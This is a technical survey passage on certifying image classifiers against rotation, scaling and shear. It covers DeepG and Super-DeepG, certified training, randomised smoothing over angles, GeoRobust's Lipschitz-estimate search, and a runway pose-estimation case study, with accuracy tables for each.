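Real pixels don't follow straight lines. Balunovic, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, therefore developed DeepG, which finds one line below each pixel's values and one above. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe how it works:

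1. Split the range of angles into short intervals, such as 1 degree each.
2. Rotate the image by several sample angles in an interval. For each pixel, fit one line just below the sampled values and one just above.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how fast the distance between the pixel's value and each line can change with the angle.
4. Measure that distance at many closely spaced angles, then move the lines far enough apart to cover all the angles in between.
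5. Pass the bounds through the network to get a lower bound on the margin. If it is positive for every interval, certify the image.

Step 4 applies the reasoning of the repaired grid search to pixels instead of the network's scores. This makes a strict proof possible because the interpolation formula determines how fast a pixel can change. In Cohen and colleagues' MNIST test, a pixel could change by at most about 0.5 per degree. With 250 measurements per degree, every angle lies within 0.002 degrees of a measured one, so the lines have to move only about 0.001.

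DeepG took about 40 minutes to check one CIFAR-10 image for rotations of up to 10 degrees. Cohen and colleagues, who work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, replaced its slow optimisation steps with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. Their version, Super-DeepG, certified the same share of images in under 8 seconds each. These are its results on 100 images per row:

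| Images | Transformation | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Rotation up to 30° | 98% | 98% |
| MNIST | Scaling up to 2% | 100% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation up to 10° | 74% | 65% |
| CIFAR-10 | Scaling up to 1% | 79% | 75% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Rotation up to 5° | 59% | 18% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Scaling up to 2% | 59% | 36% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Shear up to 2% | 59% | 48% |

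Tiny ImageNet has 64-by-64-pixel images in 200 classes, so it is much easier than ImageNet. The scaling ranges are also very small. Enlarging a CIFAR-10 image by 1% moves its edges by 0.16 pixels.

*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) bounds pixel values more closely by joining several line segments. With 6-degree intervals, this method certified 91% of MNIST images for rotations of up to 30 degrees, while Super-DeepG certified 86%. But Super-DeepG is fast enough to use 1-degree intervals, which raised its figure to 98%, so shorter intervals helped more than closer bounds did. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) extends verification from two-dimensional transformations to changes of camera viewpoint, which add perspective effects that affine transformations lack.

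### Training a network to be certifiable

A network can also learn to give good results under interval bounds. Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, draw a random angle for each batch of training images and take a small interval around it. As Chiang and colleagues did for patches, they train on the worst scores that the interval bounds allow. Their loss combines the error on these scores with the ordinary error on the rotated images.

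Training a classifier to be provably robust to rotation and scaling requires a verifier fast enough to run at every training step. Yang and colleagues noticed that the interpolation weights depend on the angles and the image size but not on the pixel values, so a verifier can calculate them once for a whole batch. Their verifier was 60 to 42,600 times faster than earlier ones.

Cohen and colleagues later tested networks trained this way on 10,000 images per dataset. Yang and colleagues' verifier certified 94.2% of MNIST images for rotations of up to 30 degrees and 63.2% of CIFAR-10 images for rotations of up to 10 degrees. The proof for each CIFAR-10 image used 100,000 intervals of 0.0002 degrees. On a CIFAR-10 network without this training, the same verifier certified at most 23% of images, however short the intervals, while Super-DeepG certified 65%.

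On Tiny ImageNet, the specially trained network labelled only 26% of unaltered images correctly, and the verifier certified 13.1% for rotations of up to 5 degrees. Super-DeepG certified 18% on an ordinary network with 59% accuracy. The difference between 13.1% and 18% could be due to chance, because the second figure is based on 100 images, but the ordinary network is clearly more accurate on unaltered images.

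### Smoothing over random angles

Fischer and colleagues apply randomised smoothing to the rotation angle instead of the pixels. Their classifier rotates the image by many random angles, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and outputs the most common label. If an attacker has already rotated the image, the random angles are centred on a different value, but a label with a large enough lead will still be the most common.

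Let p_A be a lower bound on the probability of the winning label and p_B an upper bound on the probability of any other. The label can't change for any rotation up to

r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 30 degrees, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the range is 15 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 38 degrees. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, it falls to about 25 degrees. The network's structure doesn't matter, so the method works for large networks.

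The formula assumes that rotating an image twice gives the same result as rotating it once by the combined angle, but interpolation makes this false. The same problem occurs with shifts. If the row 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 moves half a pixel to the right, interpolation gives 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0. Moving it back gives 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0 instead of the original row.

Fischer and colleagues bound the interpolation error in ℓ2 distance, then add a second layer of smoothing, with ordinary pixel noise, so that the classifier tolerates errors of that size. For rotations of up to 30 degrees, they certified 85% of images on MNIST, 50% on a version of ImageNet with ten broad classes, and only 6% on ImageNet with all 1,000 classes. The two ImageNet guarantees are weaker because, to save time, they estimated the interpolation error from ten random attack angles per image, so formally those certificates hold only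 against random attacks.

As with patches, a deployed system may receive an image that an attacker has already altered. Proving that this image is robust to further rotation doesn't prove that the classifier would give the original the same label, because rotating the image back doesn't restore the original pixels. One of Fischer and colleagues' methods computes the range of possible values for each original pixel and bounds the error over all of them. Another, which takes less computation, uses an error limit measured on training images. With this second method, they certified that 91 of 100 adversarially rotated MNIST digits had the same label as their originals, and that this label was correct.

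*TSS* (2020) also combines smoothing with bounds on interpolation error for both rotation and scaling, and its certified accuracy is much higher. *GSmooth* (2022) extends smoothing to transformations that are too complicated for this kind of analysis.

Smoothing certificates hold only with high probability because the program estimates p_A and p_B from a limited number of samples. At 99% confidence, testing 1,000 images should produce no more than ten false certificates on average. Yang and colleagues argue that even this error rate may be unacceptable in safety-critical uses such as driving. They also point out that smoothing can require up to 10,000 runs of the network per image.

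### Global search with an estimated rate

*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents GeoRobust, a tool that needs only a model's outputs. It treats the allowed angles, shifts and scales as a box and looks for the point in it with the lowest margin. At each step it queries the model at the centres of smaller boxes, picks the boxes that could contain the minimum for some plausible rate of change in the margin, and divides them into thirds. Unlike a gradient attack, this search can't get stuck at a local peak of the loss, because it eventually divides every box.

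If the margin has a finite Lipschitz constant K, the search is certain to approach the true minimum. After T steps over n parameters, each scaled to a range of length 1, the remaining gap is less than K × (T + 1)^(−1/n). If the margin changes by at most 0.3 per degree over a range of 60 degrees, K is 18. Guaranteeing a gap below 0.1 then takes about 180 steps with one parameter but 5.8 million with three, if K stays the same. K is usually unknown, so there is no way to tell when the search has gone far enough.

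GeoRobust therefore estimates how fast the margin can change from the steepest slope between the points it has queried. It multiplies this slope by the distance from the centre of the best box to its edge, then subtracts the result from the margin at the centre. If the margin is 0.05, the steepest slope 0.3 per degree and the distance 0.1 degrees, the estimated minimum is 0.02 and the image counts as verified. If the true rate is 0.6 per degree, the minimum could be −0.01. The estimate can also fail if the true minimum lies in a different box.

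This is weaker than a high-probability certificate, which has a known error rate. The table compares methods on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues tested GeoRobust on the network that *TSS* used. They took the other methods' figures from earlier papers, which did not all use the same network.

| Method | Guarantee | Rotation up to 10° | Rotation up to 30° | Scaling up to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepG | Strict proof | 62.5% | 10.6% | 0% |
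| Fischer and colleagues | High probability | 37% | 22% | not tested |
| *GSmooth* | High probability | 65.6% | not tested | 54.3% |
| *TSS* | High probability | 70.6% | 63.6% | 58.8% |
| GeoRobust | Estimated rate | 74.8% | 66.4% | 63.4% |
| Grid search | None | 74.8% | 66.4% | 63.4% |

GeoRobust's figures match the grid search exactly. This is good evidence that GeoRobust's search works, but a grid search can't confirm that the angles between grid points are safe.

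GeoRobust's main advantage is that it can handle large networks and combined transformations. Wang and colleagues tested 18 ImageNet models with rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels and scaling of up to 10%. Larger models generally did better, and the best was BEiT, a large vision transformer, which labelled 85.6% of unaltered images correctly. GeoRobust found errors that reduced this to 65.6%, and counted 58.2% as verified. For ResNet34, the figures were 64.4%, 10.6% and 9.0%.

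*Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation* (Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2025) also estimates a rate of change. Its method follows a single curve that winds through the whole box, so it has to search only one dimension. Zhang and colleagues identify conditions under which the result is a proof, and they found no false results on a large set of benchmarks even outside those conditions. But Cohen and colleagues exclude the method from their comparison because it doesn't provide a strict guarantee.

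### Finding a runway from a tilted camera

*Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, August 2026) applied GeoRobust to a system that estimates an aircraft's position from a photograph of the runway. A network finds the runway's four corners, and a geometric calculation uses them to locate the aircraft. Theau and Ducoffe rotated 100 images to imitate the aircraft rolling, and counted a position error of more than 1,000 metres as a failure.

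GeoRobust found the most failures, while a gradient attack did no better than random sampling, as in Engstrom and colleagues' tests on classifiers. Within 2,600 metres of the runway, GeoRobust made the system fail on over 90% of images using rolls of up to about 15 degrees. At medium and long distances, this took rolls of up to about 30 degrees.

With rolls of up to 15 degrees, GeoRobust narrowed the search to less than 20% of the range within ten steps. The search only postpones the remaining regions and would return to them later, so Theau and Ducoffe go too far in describing them as mathematically safe. The guarantee of reaching the worst case also requires the error to change continuously, but the error jumps to a preset 5,000 metres whenever the network fails to find the runway. Theau and Ducoffe more cautiously propose using the search to find small regions that a strict verifier could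 then check.

### Why patches need different proofs

Rotation proofs are feasible because a rotation has few parameters. A program can divide a range of 20 degrees into 20 intervals, or even 100,000, and check them all. It can't do this for a 32-by-32 colour patch, because splitting each of its 3,072 values into just two halves would give 2^3072 combinations. Patch proofs depend instead on the patch's small area. Strip voting and double masking both need a view of the image that excludes the patch, but rotation changes almost every pixel, so no strip or mask leaves an unaltered view.

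Neither certificate covers the other attack. A photograph with a patch isn't a rotated version of the original, so a rotation proof doesn't cover it. A rotated photograph differs from the original in far more than one small square, so a patch certificate doesn't cover it. A patch certificate does cover rotation of the patch itself, if the rotated patch still fits inside the assumed square. For example, a 32-pixel square turned by 45 degrees needs a square of about 46 pixels.

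An attacker can also rotate a photograph and then add a patch. An image certified separately against patches and rotations may still be vulnerable to this, because neither certificate covers the combination. A joint proof could show that the classifier gives the right label under every pair of PatchCleanser's masks at every allowed angle. With 666 masked images and 20 intervals of 1 degree, that would require 13,320 checks per image, or about 21 minutes at Super-DeepG's fastest speed on CIFAR-10.
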